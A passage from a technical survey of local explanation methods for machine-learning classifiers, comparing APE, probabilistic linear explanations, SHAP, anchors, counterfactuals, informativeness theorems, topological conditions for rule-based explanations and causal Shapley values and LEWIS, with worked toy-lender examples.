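Delaunay reports that adherence was 0.124 higher on average where the test approved a linear explanation. Of the 60 combinations, 39 had enough approved and rejected cases to compare. Approved cases scored higher in 37 of these, and the average difference across all 39 was 0.11. The two exceptions both involve random forests. On Titanic, approved cases scored 0.973 and rejected ones 1.000, but only four cases were rejected. The Cat Blobs result is harder to dismiss, because the test approved half of the 100 predictions, and these scored 0.874 against 0.958 for the rest. Delaunay attributes high scores among rejected cases to data that has several clusters but can still be largely separated by one cut.

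Whether the test approved a linear explanation depended mainly on the dataset. With every classifier, it rejected nearly all cases on Blood, Mortality and Diabetes and very few on Circles and Titanic. The classifier also had some effect, most clearly on Adult, where rejections ranged from 25% for the voting ensemble to 65% for boosted trees. In Circles, one class forms a ring around the other, so no straight line separates the two. The test still approved at least 91% of cases because a small enough section of a circle is almost straight. A model's overall shape is therefore a poor guide to whether a linear explanation suits a particular prediction.

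The test's approval doesn't guarantee a good fit. On Adult with the voting ensemble, approved surrogates matched the model on only 33% of the points, although with two classes, always predicting the more common one would match at least half. On Cancer, the test approved at least 79% of the predictions, and their surrogates matched the model about half the time or less. The test also rejected every prediction of the neural network on Mortality, where the linear surrogates had an adherence of 1.000. The test indicates which of two linear explanations for the same model is likely to fit better, but a practitioner still has to measure the chosen one's adherence.

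Delaunay also tested faithfulness, using models whose important features he knew. He set half the features to zero during training so that the models couldn't learn from them, then compared each linear explanation's ranking of the features with the model's own. Across seven datasets, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was close to 1 where the test indicated that a linear explanation fits, and lower elsewhere. But for the random forest and the boosted trees, the model's ranking was an average over the whole dataset, so a correct explanation of a single prediction can differ from it.

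### Results on text

For text, APE finds the closest counterfactual by replacing words with related ones, first one at a time and then several at a time. One version takes replacements from WordNet, a database of related words, and another uses words that a language model represents as similar. The cluster test then runs on word counts or on the language model's numerical representation of the text.

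Delaunay tried the test on three datasets (film reviews, real and fake headlines, and news articles by topic) with four models each. Explanations the test approved had higher adherence than those it rejected in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the average difference was less than 0.01. He concludes that following the test guarantees higher adherence, which the two exceptions contradict. The clearer exception is the language model BERT on the news-topic dataset, Ag News, where approved explanations scored 0.925 and rejected ones 0.965.

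A deletion test gave a different result for the same combination. Removing the words the explanation ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.56 for approved cases and 0.21 for rejected ones. So the approved explanations matched BERT less closely but better identified the words it depended on. Deletion had a larger effect for approved cases in 11 of the 12 combinations, although outside Ag News the difference was always below 0.05. The thesis's two sets of text results assign the same rejection rates to different models, so it is unclear which figures belong to which model, except for BERT's.

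### Is choosing better than always using one form?

Delaunay compared APE with LIME and with Local Surrogate, an earlier method that fits its linear function around the closest counterfactual. On tabular data, APE, which chooses the form of explanation for each prediction, had an adherence 0.21 higher on average than either method. It also did better on text with every model. The version of APE that used Anchors for its rules had a higher average adherence than the version that used small trees, but its adherence varied more.

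These results don't show that choosing between a linear explanation and a rule is better than always using a rule. APE might have won simply because its rules score well. Delaunay acknowledges that the figures could be read this way, and responds by pointing to how often APE chose each form. The thesis doesn't compare APE with Anchors alone and small trees alone, which would have settled the question. The scores are also hard to compare because each method was scored in the region where it trained its surrogate. LIME samples around the input and Local Surrogate around the counterfactual, so they were tested on different points.

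The ablation study, which removes parts of the method to see whether they matter, has a similar weakness. Adherence fell when Delaunay removed either the cluster test or the separability test, and he concludes that the two complement each other. On text, he also found that checking only one class for clusters was not enough. But APE approves a linear explanation only if the sample passes every test, so removing a test can only replace rules with linear explanations. If rules generally score higher, adherence would fall even if the removed test had been rejecting cases at random. Replacing the test with one that rejects the same number of cases at random would show whether it matters which cases are rejected.

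APE also chooses a rule by default when its test rejects a linear explanation. Delaunay states that the test cannot predict how well an anchor or other rule will perform, and leaves a test for rules to future work. A rejection means that the nearby boundary is complicated, and anchors can grow so long near a boundary that Ribeiro and colleagues suggested using LIME there instead. A rule from APE is therefore worth checking for precision, coverage and length before showing it to anyone.

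APE also has no causal option. Its counterfactuals change only the model's inputs, so adding two imaginary children to the Titanic passenger's record changes the network's output but isn't evidence about his real chances of survival. The test doesn't directly apply to SHAP either, which Delaunay left out of the comparison because it doesn't produce a local linear approximation.

A surrogate can also use regression splines, which join straight pieces so that a feature's slope can change from one range to the next. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses this method and reports an average error 32% lower than that of other local methods on its benchmarks. In the Moons example, such a surrogate could rise on the left and fall on the right, but the first feature would no longer have a single score.

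### A linear form that includes rules

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, express rules and linear functions in one format. The paper extends their earlier work on models that predict a number, *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (2025), to classifiers. They note that exact rules can be too long to read. In their example, guaranteeing a loan approval takes six conditions, including citizenship and the age of the account. Two conditions, an income of at least 65,000 and debt of at most 30% of income, might be enough for all but 2% of the applicants who satisfy them. They call this 2% the relevance error, which for a classifier equals one minus the rule's precision.

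A rule cannot show the direction or size of a feature's effect. Suppose the model sets an interest rate of 8%, and the important features are a low debt ratio and a short credit history. Weights can show that the low debt ratio lowered the rate by 3 percentage points and the short history raised it by 11.

To allow for both forms, Koriche and colleagues code every feature as +1 or −1 and define an explanation as a list of weights *w* with two constraints. At most *k* weights can be non-zero, and the weighted sum must equal the model's output for the input being explained, so *w*·*x* = *f*(*x*). They call the second constraint anchoring, which has nothing to do with the Anchors method. It is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. The relevance error is then

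$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z)-f(x)\bigr)^2\;\Big|\;w\cdot z=w\cdot x\Bigr].$$

This is the average squared difference in output between *x* and the inputs with the same weighted sum. The factor of 1/4 makes a wrong class count as 1 when the classes are +1 and −1.

A rule is a linear explanation whose non-zero weights all have the same size, with signs that make each feature of *x* count in the same direction. The first applicant to the toy lender has an income, savings and a guarantor. If we code a loan as +1 and give income and savings weights of 1/2 each, the sum is 1 only if both are present. The explanation therefore covers the same people as the rule "income and savings", with a relevance error of 0.

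Other weights can describe groups that no single rule describes. Suppose an applicant has an income and savings but no guarantor, and the weights are 1 for income and 1/2 for each of the others. Her sum is 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1. The only other combination that gives 1 is an income and a guarantor without savings. Applicants with either combination get the loan, so the relevance error is again 0, and the explanation shows that a guarantor can replace savings. But the guarantee covers only people with exactly the same sum. An applicant with all three has a sum of 2, so the guarantee doesn't cover her, although she too gets the loan.

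### Finding the weights

Minimising the relevance error directly is out of reach for neural networks of realistic size. It would mean searching through all the possible sets of features and, for each, averaging over an exponentially large number of inputs. Koriche and colleagues minimise the fidelity error instead,

$$F(w)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(w\cdot z-f(z)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

which is the surrogate's average error over a whole neighbourhood. They sample the neighbourhood by letting each feature keep its original value with probability *p*, independently of the others. They then prove that

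$$R(w)\le \frac{F(w)}{p^{\,k}}.$$

Let *A* be the set of inputs with the same weighted sum as *x*. Because of anchoring, the surrogate's value everywhere in *A* is *f*(*x*), so its average error there is exactly *R*. Errors outside *A* can't be negative, so *F* is at least *R* times the probability of *A*. *A* includes every input that agrees with *x* on the features with non-zero weights, so its probability is at least *pᵏ*. With *p* at 0.73 and five non-zero weights, as in the main experiments, *R* is at most 4.8 times *F*. A low relevance error doesn't guarantee a low *F*, because the explanation can still fit badly outside *A*.

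One of the two algorithms solves the sampled problem exactly, given enough time. The other, which is approximate, repeatedly improves the fit, cuts the number of weights back to *k* and restores anchoring. Within its two-minute limit, the exact method proved its answer optimal for every dataset with up to 69 coded features, but for only 2 of 60 predictions on the larger datasets. The approximate method took less than 0.15 seconds on average for every dataset and gave almost the same quality.

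The experiments compared both algorithms with LIME and MAPLE, another linear explainer, on neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets, using ten predictions per dataset. MAPLE usually returned far more than five weights. LIME returned no more than five, but its explanation did not match the model's output at the explained input in any of the 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the error was greater than 1, half the distance between the two classes.

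LIME still often had the lower fidelity error, and the toy lender example shows why. With all inputs equally likely, the best fit using a constant and income is −1/4 + 3/4 × income, with a fidelity error of 3/32. It gives the first applicant a value of 1/2, but the model's output for her is 1. The best anchored version is "income", which gives her the correct value but has a higher fidelity error of 1/8. In the experiments, LIME's advantage in fidelity grew with the gap between its value for the input being explained and the model's output, with a correlation of 0.92.

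On relevance error, by contrast, LIME did worse than the exact method on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. Its error was typically 1.3 times the exact method's, and on Credit Approval it was 0.043 against 0.007. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. Each average covers only ten predictions per dataset, and the errors vary widely among them, but the direction of the difference is consistent.

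### Does this remove the choice?

In principle, a practitioner could use this format for every prediction and let the weights come out equal where a rule is appropriate, but the experiments don't test whether that happens. Koriche and colleagues left out Anchors because it doesn't return a linear function, so there is no evidence that five weights achieve a lower relevance error than a five-condition rule. Their explanations were also often less precise than an anchor is meant to be. On seven of the eight classification datasets, the exact method's average relevance error was between 0.07 and 0.23, or a precision of 0.77 to 0.93. Ribeiro and colleagues required anchors to have a precision of 0.95, although they measured it on differently sampled inputs.

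Minimising the fidelity error can also miss a good rule when the features interact. Suppose a model returns +1 if its two features match and −1 if they differ, and we want to explain its prediction for the input where both are +1. With a budget of two weights and all four inputs equally likely, an explanation that gives each feature a weight of 1/2 has a fidelity error of 3/8. So does one that gives 1/2 to the first feature and 1/2 to a constant, and no other choice has a lower error. The first explanation amounts to the rule "both features are +1" and has a relevance error of 0. The second covers every input whose first feature is +1, and half of those get the opposite prediction. Sampling more heavily around the explained input breaks the tie in favour of the rule, so the result depends on a neighbourhood setting the user chooses, much as with LIME.

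Koriche and colleagues acknowledge that their linear form cannot represent interactions, and suggest adding products of features in future work. The linear form also requires yes-or-no features, so they split most numerical features into four ranges. This would help with the Moons example, because the outer ranges of the first feature could both count against the prediction while a middle range counted in favour. But each range uses one of the five weights, so a single numerical feature could take most of them. The method doesn't produce counterfactuals, so finding out what would change the decision still requires a separate search, like the one in APE's first step.

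## When is a model too complex for a local explanation to be informative?

In both APE and the linear format of Koriche and colleagues, the quality of an explanation is how well it fits the model near one input. But people usually want an explanation to work out something else, such as what the model would decide after a pay rise. Günther and colleagues study when an explanation allows any such conclusion. They conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple, and they prove a version of this for tabular data.

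### What an explanation rules out

The recipient of an explanation starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of models that the lender might be using, such as all decision trees. She then learns the prediction for her own input *x*₀, which leaves

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}.$$

Next she receives the explanation. The models still possible, $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, are those in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ for which the same explanation would also be correct. Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one model. To be informative, it must also narrow down what the model could do on other inputs. Draw a random sample *S* of *n* inputs and list every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give on it. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it makes this list shorter:

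$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0.$$

Suppose a lender's model looks only at income and refuses an applicant who earns 20,000. The lender explains that she would get the loan if she earned 45,000, which is a counterfactual explanation. If she knows that the model uses a single income threshold, her refusal alone leaves three possibilities for two other applicants who earn 30,000 and 50,000: both are refused, both are accepted, or only the higher earner is accepted. The counterfactual is informative because it rules out the possibility that both are refused.

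If the model may make any number of cuts, all four combinations are possible both before and after we see the counterfactual. The counterfactual is still non-trivial, because it rules out every model that refuses people with an income of exactly 45,000. But it is not informative, because a random sample will almost never include anyone with exactly that income.

An explanation can also be uninformative because the recipient already knows the information in it. For example, the gradient adds nothing for someone who knows that the model is linear and knows its slopes.

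### Results for each method

In these results, a function is differentiable if it has a slope at every point, and a tree's depth is the largest number of cuts between its root and a leaf.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on slope; polynomials of any degree | Functions with limits on both slope and curvature; polynomials with limits on degree and coefficients |
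| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor with precision exactly 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees with a depth limit; Lipschitz functions, if the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score |
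| Closest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

Gradients can fail as explanations because the slope at one point may not reflect the model's behaviour around it. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000*x*) to a straight line changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change the slope by 10. A model can therefore be almost exactly linear and still have a gradient that is uninformative about its behaviour elsewhere. Limiting the curvature prevents this, whereas limiting only the slope still lets it change abruptly next to the input.

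A Lipschitz function has a limit on how fast its output can change. Suppose a lender's score changes by at most 0.1 for each €1,000 of income, and a counterfactual's score is 0.2 above the threshold for a loan. Anyone whose income is within less than €2,000 of the counterfactual's, and who is otherwise identical, must also get the loan.

The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most surprising, because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models, apart from a constant. But without a limit on tree depth, knowing the contribution of an income of 30,000 doesn't narrow down the contribution of an income of 30,001.

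Exact anchors and closest counterfactuals avoid these problems because each guarantees the prediction over a whole region. Everyone who satisfies an exact anchor's rule gets the same prediction as the input, and so does everyone nearer to the input than its closest counterfactual. The usual software doesn't provide these guarantees, because Anchors estimates precision from samples and most counterfactual searches are heuristic.

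### A proof with a small tree

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that the scores for *x*₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with *x*₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such inputs.

Take a lender with two features, income and savings, which are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its tree has one cut, granting a loan (output 1) if income is at least 0.5 and refusing it (output 0) otherwise. The average output is 1/2. An applicant at (0.7, 0.4) gets the loan, with SHAP scores of 1/2 for income and 0 for savings. Someone else, at (0.2, 0.9), is refused. To show that the applicant can't infer this refusal from her scores, we build a tree that accepts the other person and leaves the scores unchanged:

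1. Draw a square with sides of 0.1 around (0.2, 0.9) and change the output inside it from 0 to 1. This raises the average output by 0.01.
2. Draw a square of the same size around (0.9, 0.9) and change the output inside it from 1 to 0. The average returns to 1/2.
3. Neither square contains an income of 0.7 or savings of 0.4, so the outputs for inputs that share a value with the applicant are unchanged. Her SHAP scores are therefore still 1/2 and 0.

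The same construction works for any finite sample if the squares are small enough. But the new tree needs several levels of cuts, while the original has one. If the applicant knew the tree had a single cut and output only 0 or 1, her scores would identify it completely. A savings score of 0 would mean the cut is on income, and an average of 1/2 would place it at 0.5.

For a general depth limit *K*, the proof uses a sample that takes all 2*ᴷ* leaves to fit, so none are left to correct the average. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, but one of depth 20 can have over a million. A very high depth limit therefore makes SHAP informative in the formal sense but gives the applicant little she can use.

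### Several explanations

Collecting more explanations doesn't help. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results in the table still hold for any finite number of inputs, each with its own explanation. If the model class is rich enough, adjusting a model in tiny regions can make it match every explanation, whatever its outputs on the sample. Averages and plots of many SHAP scores don't help either, since they contain no more information than the scores.

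Anchors are an exception if their rules overlap. Suppose "has savings" covers 20% of applicants with a precision of 0.9, and "has savings and is under 30" covers 10% with a precision of 0.8. Each rule is wrong for 2% of all applicants, so everyone the broader rule gets wrong is under 30. The two imperfect anchors therefore imply an exact rule, that savers aged 30 or over always get the stated prediction.

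### Choosing by model class

For a linear model, the prediction and the gradient determine the whole model. For a shallow tree, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals are all informative, but the gradient is useless because it is zero everywhere except at the cuts. For a deep tree or a random forest, an exact rule or a counterfactual guaranteed to be the closest is better than SHAP. In a single tree, the path from the root to the input's leaf is already an exact rule. For a neural network, a gradient should be reported with a limit on curvature, and an ordinary counterfactual with its score and a limit on how fast the output changes.

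The recipient also has to know about the restriction. APE tests a particular model near a particular input, whereas these theorems concern what the recipient knows. If a bank uses a tree with three cuts but an applicant doesn't know this, she can't draw a safe conclusion from her SHAP scores.

The definition is stricter than many practical decisions require, because it counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 is uninformative for deep trees, since any particular group of people who satisfy it could all be exceptions. If three people are drawn at random from those who satisfy the rule, the chance that all three are exceptions is only 1 in 8,000. Someone who needs only a probable answer can use such an anchor, even though it guarantees nothing about any individual. Günther and colleagues leave extending the definition to high-probability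 conclusions for future work.

The definition is lenient in another respect, because it counts an explanation as informative even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around the input, provided that the region has positive probability. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

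### Are trained models this badly behaved?

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) argues that an applicant cannot take it for granted that a bank's model has no tiny squares cut out of it. For a recipient who has only the explanation, this answers the objection that no bank would use such a model, but it doesn't show how often trained models mislead people.

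*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that have local accuracy and treat each feature separately when the model has no interactions. For flexible models such as neural networks, someone who sees only a feature's score can, in the worst case, do no better than guess how the model responds to small changes in that feature.

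Bilodeau and colleagues consider average cases. Suppose the model is *ax*² − *x*, the input is *x* = 1, and the baseline inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 3/4. The score is *a*/4 − 1 and the slope at the input is 2*a* − 1. For any *a* between 1/2 and 4, the score is negative although increasing *x* would raise the output. If *a* comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens 31% of the time. They state that for models of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, the score has the wrong sign in between a quarter and half of cases. They omit the condition that the baseline has a mean of 0, without which the rate can be much lower.

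The experiments on trained models used eight tabular and image datasets, with ten neural networks trained on each. For 20 test cases per dataset, the experiments varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and measured whether higher or lower values gave the higher average output. Predictions of this result based on SHAP or Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

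So the problem also occurs outside contrived models. But the experiment tests SHAP on a task it wasn't designed for, since its scores compare the input with a baseline and don't measure a local slope. The experiment also includes no tree models. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant, one can resubmit her application with several higher incomes.

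### Supplying the missing information

*We Need Explanation Cards* proposes cards that give the recipient facts about the model along with the explanation. The paper describes a 32-year-old with a balance of $4,000 who is told that she would get a loan if her balance were $14,000. Her plan to save $5,000 a year assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 would do no harm, but neither assumption follows from the counterfactual.

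A card states the region in which the advice holds. In one example, from a decision tree trained on German credit data, the counterfactual is for the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 marks. According to the card, any larger amount also works, as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing doesn't matter, but a change of job might. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with such a region, either around the counterfactual or around the original input. The region may be very small, so the card also has to include its size.

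SHAP scores need a further check. In an example on heart disease, the SHAP score for age rises with age among similar patients, yet raising one patient's age alone lowers his predicted risk. This can happen because changing his age also changes the scores of his other features. The card therefore varies the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If these are far apart, the SHAP plot isn't reliable for judging the effect of age.

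Variance in SHAP scores also provides a numerical test. Within a region, let ε be the largest variance of any feature's SHAP score among points that share the same value of that feature. A sum of one-feature functions can then approximate the model with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε, where *d* is the number of features. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01. When ε is small, each feature's SHAP scores therefore show roughly how the prediction changes with that feature in the region.

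### Explanations as local approximations

Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation implies about other inputs. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) starts instead from the inputs on which a method approximates the model. It shows that eight methods all fit a linear function to the model and differ only in how they alter the input and what they match in the model.

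| How the input changes | Methods that match outputs | Methods that match slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the features | C-LIME | SmoothGrad; Vanilla Gradient as the noise shrinks to zero |
| The whole input scaled towards zero | – | Integrated Gradients; Gradient × Input as the scaling factor approaches 1 |
| Some features set to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion | – |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features, and Occlusion reports how much the output changes when one feature is removed.

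Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let 𝒢 be the set of simple functions that can serve as explanations, and ℓ the error of one of them at an input. The distance between the model and this set is the smallest worst-case error:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_{x}\ell(f,g,x).$$

Even if an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*. To prove this, take the input where the explanation's error is largest. The error there is at least *d*, because every function in 𝒢 has a worst-case error of at least *d*. A neighbourhood of the original input that is large enough to include this one therefore contains an error of at least *d*.

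For the toy lender from earlier, which requires an income and either savings or a guarantor, the linear function with the smallest maximum error is −1/3 + 2/3 × income + 1/3 × savings + 1/3 × guarantor. It is wrong by 1/3 on several of the eight inputs, so every linear explanation of this lender is off by at least 1/3 on at least one input.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood can extend to inputs that nobody cares about. If the model is linear, *d* is 0 and the theorem doesn't guarantee that there will be any error. But it does show that looking for the best explanation makes no sense without first choosing a neighbourhood.

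Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization data to predict life expectancy. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely affect the output. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradient did best. They found the same pattern on data about home-equity loans. A deletion test can therefore favour a method because the test and the method alter the input in the same way.

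Han and colleagues propose choosing a method by a principle called model recovery, which says that if the model belongs to the class of simple functions used for explanations, the explanation should reproduce it exactly. When the features are continuous and the model is linear, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradient and C-LIME return the model's weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the first three for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion for yes-or-no features. For features with several discrete values, they conclude that none of the eight is suitable and that users should design a new method.

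Part of this advice reflects only the difference between slopes and contributions that also separated the gradient methods on COMPAS. Han and colleagues note that a small change to what Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input match would make them return the weights as well. Their objection to switching continuous features on and off is stronger. If the model is a sine wave whose output is zero both at the input and when the feature is set to zero, such a method finds no effect, however much the output varies in between.

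Of the three methods recommended for continuous data, only C-LIME is suitable for tree models, because it needs just the model's outputs and can measure the average trend across many splits.

### Which classifiers can rules describe?

Exact rules are informative even for deep trees, but only if they exist. In *The Shape of Explanations*, Mullins (2023) uses topology, the mathematics of regions and their boundaries, to work out when they do. He considers a family of rules, such as all boxes with a lower and an upper limit on each feature. Every input must satisfy at least one rule, and any input that satisfies two rules must also satisfy a rule that lies within their overlap. A classifier is explainable if every input, apart from some edge cases, satisfies a rule under which the prediction never changes. The edge cases must have zero coverage and be topologically negligible, like the points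 on a smooth decision boundary.

Mullins proves that a classifier is explainable exactly when the region of each class is a union of rules plus edge cases. A linear classifier is explainable because any point off the boundary has a small box around it that lies on the same side. The shape of the rules hardly matters, since a small enough ball fits inside any box and vice versa.

A majority vote of explainable classifiers is also explainable. Around almost any input, each classifier has a region in which its vote is constant. Where these regions overlap, no vote changes, so the majority stays the same. Random forests are therefore explainable. A classifier that gives one class to rational numbers and the other to irrational numbers is not explainable, because every interval contains both. Mullins conjectures that all classifiers in practical use are explainable, but he calls the conjecture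 imprecise and doesn't prove it.

An exact rule can still be too narrow to be useful. In a forest of several hundred deep trees, the overlap of all the leaves that contain an applicant might cover only incomes between 30,100 and 30,400. The theorem sets no minimum coverage. Mullins explains that a minimum is difficult to add because two rules that each cover 10% of applicants may overlap in only 1%, so no rule that is large enough fits inside the overlap. The characterisation also fails if rules allow exceptions, as they do in Anchors, because a rule's region may then include inputs from several classes.

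Coverage can be meaningless if nobody knows how the inputs are distributed. For example, the ranges "income above 30,000" and "income above 60,000" both have infinite length, although the first includes the second. In such cases, Mullins recommends using only rules that limit every unbounded feature, so each rule needs at least one condition for each of these features. With a representative sample of applicants, one can instead estimate the coverage of both rules and keep them short.

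## When do the data justify a causal explanation?

Querying a lender's model is enough to find out how its decision would change if an entry on the application form were different. Predicting how the decision would change if the applicant got a better-paid job also requires knowing which of the applicant's other features the job would change, and the model contains no information about that.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of ice cream sales and drownings. In a model that predicts drownings from sales, raising the sales figure raises the prediction, so sales have an effect inside the model. In reality, hot weather increases both sales and drownings, so banning ice cream would not prevent drownings.

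A causal graph records the missing knowledge as arrows from each cause to its direct effects. Researchers write do(*X* = *x*) for setting a variable from outside, as opposed to observing that it has the value *x*. If the graph shows a set of measured variables *C* that accounts for every non-causal link between *X* and an outcome *y*, the effect of setting *X* follows from ordinary data:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_c P(y\mid c,x)\,P(c).$$

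Data alone usually can't determine the causal graph. Suppose income and home ownership are independent among people with the same savings. Income may lead to savings and savings to a home, or the arrows may run the other way, or savings may cause both. All three graphs imply the same pattern in the data, but a pay rise would affect home ownership only in the first.

### Causal Shapley values

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change the value of a coalition to

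$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr].$$

Setting the features in *S* can now change other features, according to the graph, whereas ordinary (marginal) Shapley values leave those features as they were. Some software calls the ordinary values "interventional" because they measure the effect of intervening on the model's inputs.

The toy lender requires an income and either savings or a guarantor. Suppose half the applicants in the data have both income and savings, the other half have neither, and half of each group has a guarantor. The average prediction is then 1/2. The prediction for an applicant with all three features is 1, so her scores must sum to 1/2. The causal column assumes that income determines savings.

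| Features set to the applicant's values | Ordinary value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| income | 3/4 | 1 |
| savings | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| guarantor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| savings, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| income, savings | 1 | 1 |
| income, guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Only the second row differs. The ordinary calculation sets income to 1 and draws savings and the guarantor from the data, and three of the four equally likely combinations lead to a loan. In the causal calculation, setting income to 1 also sets savings to 1, so everyone gets the loan.

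The scores follow from the six possible orderings of the features:

1. In the ordinary version, income adds 1/4 in the two orderings where it comes first and 1/2 in the other four. Its score is 2/6 × 1/4 + 4/6 × 1/2 = 5/12.
2. Savings add 1/4 only when they come directly after income and before the guarantor, which gives 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24. The guarantor gets 1/24 in the same way.
3. In the causal version, income adds 1/2 in every ordering, so it scores 1/2 and the other two features score 0.

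The ordinary scores of 5/12, 1/24 and 1/24 measure how much each entry on the form contributed to the model's output, while the causal scores of 1/2, 0 and 0 measure how much each circumstance in the applicant's life contributed, including through its effects on her other circumstances. The guarantor's score falls from 1/24 to 0 because a guarantor affects the prediction only for people with an income and no savings, and anyone who gets an income ends up with savings.

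Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part comes from changing the feature while the distribution of the other features stays the same, and the indirect part comes from the resulting change in that distribution. Income's score of 1/2 consists of a direct 5/12 and an indirect 1/12, the effect that passes through savings.

A full causal graph is rarely available, so the method accepts a partial causal order. The user sorts the features into ordered groups and states whether the features in each group are correlated because of a shared cause or because they influence one another. In a test on bicycle rentals in Washington, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The model was a set of boosted trees, and the calculation assumed that the features were jointly normal.

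October 10 and December 3, 2012, had nearly the same temperature (13 and 13.27 °C) and similar predicted rentals (6,117 and 6,241). The ordinary scores attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal scores also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so the two explanations differed, because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Nobody knows the correct scores for this dataset, and the paper leaves it to future user studies to test whether people find the causal scores more useful.

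An earlier variant, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. This gives more credit to root causes but makes the scores sensitive to the assumed causal order. For a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, each feature scores 1/4 on an input where the model returns 1. Declaring that the first feature precedes the second changes the scores to 0 and 1/2, even if the causal link between them has zero strength. The causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

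### LEWIS and the probabilities of causation

Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, present LEWIS, a system named after the philosopher David Lewis. It scores a feature by the probability that changing it would have reversed the decision. For a higher value *x* and a lower value *x′*,

$$\begin{aligned}\text{necessity}&=P(\text{refusal if }X\text{ were }x'\mid X=x,\text{ loan}),\\ \text{sufficiency}&=P(\text{loan if }X\text{ were }x\mid X=x',\text{ refusal}).\end{aligned}$$

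A third score is the probability that a person would get the loan with *x* and be refused with *x′*. By contrast, Watson and colleagues defined necessity as the share of successful applicants who satisfy a condition, regardless of what would happen if they stopped satisfying it.

The toy lender, with income again determining savings, has these scores over the whole population:

| Feature | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
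|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| savings | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| guarantor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone who got a loan had no savings, half of them would be refused because they have no guarantor. Giving savings to those who were refused would not get any of them a loan, because they have no income. A single influence score can't show this difference. LEWIS can also compute its scores for one person or a subgroup.

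To estimate the scores from past decisions, LEWIS needs a graph, measurements of the variables that the graph says to adjust for, and monotonicity, meaning that raising a feature never turns a loan into a refusal. Sufficiency is then

$$\frac{\sum_c P(\text{loan}\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x')-P(\text{loan}\mid x')}{P(\text{refusal}\mid x')}.$$

Nothing causes income in the toy graph, so its score needs no adjustment. Everyone with an income gets the loan and nobody without one does, so the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The calculation for savings must adjust for income, which requires knowing how often people with savings and no income get a loan. The data contain no such people, so past decisions alone could not have produced the savings scores in the table. Those scores come from knowing the lender's formula. LEWIS estimates these probabilities by regression, which can return a number even where no cases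 support it.

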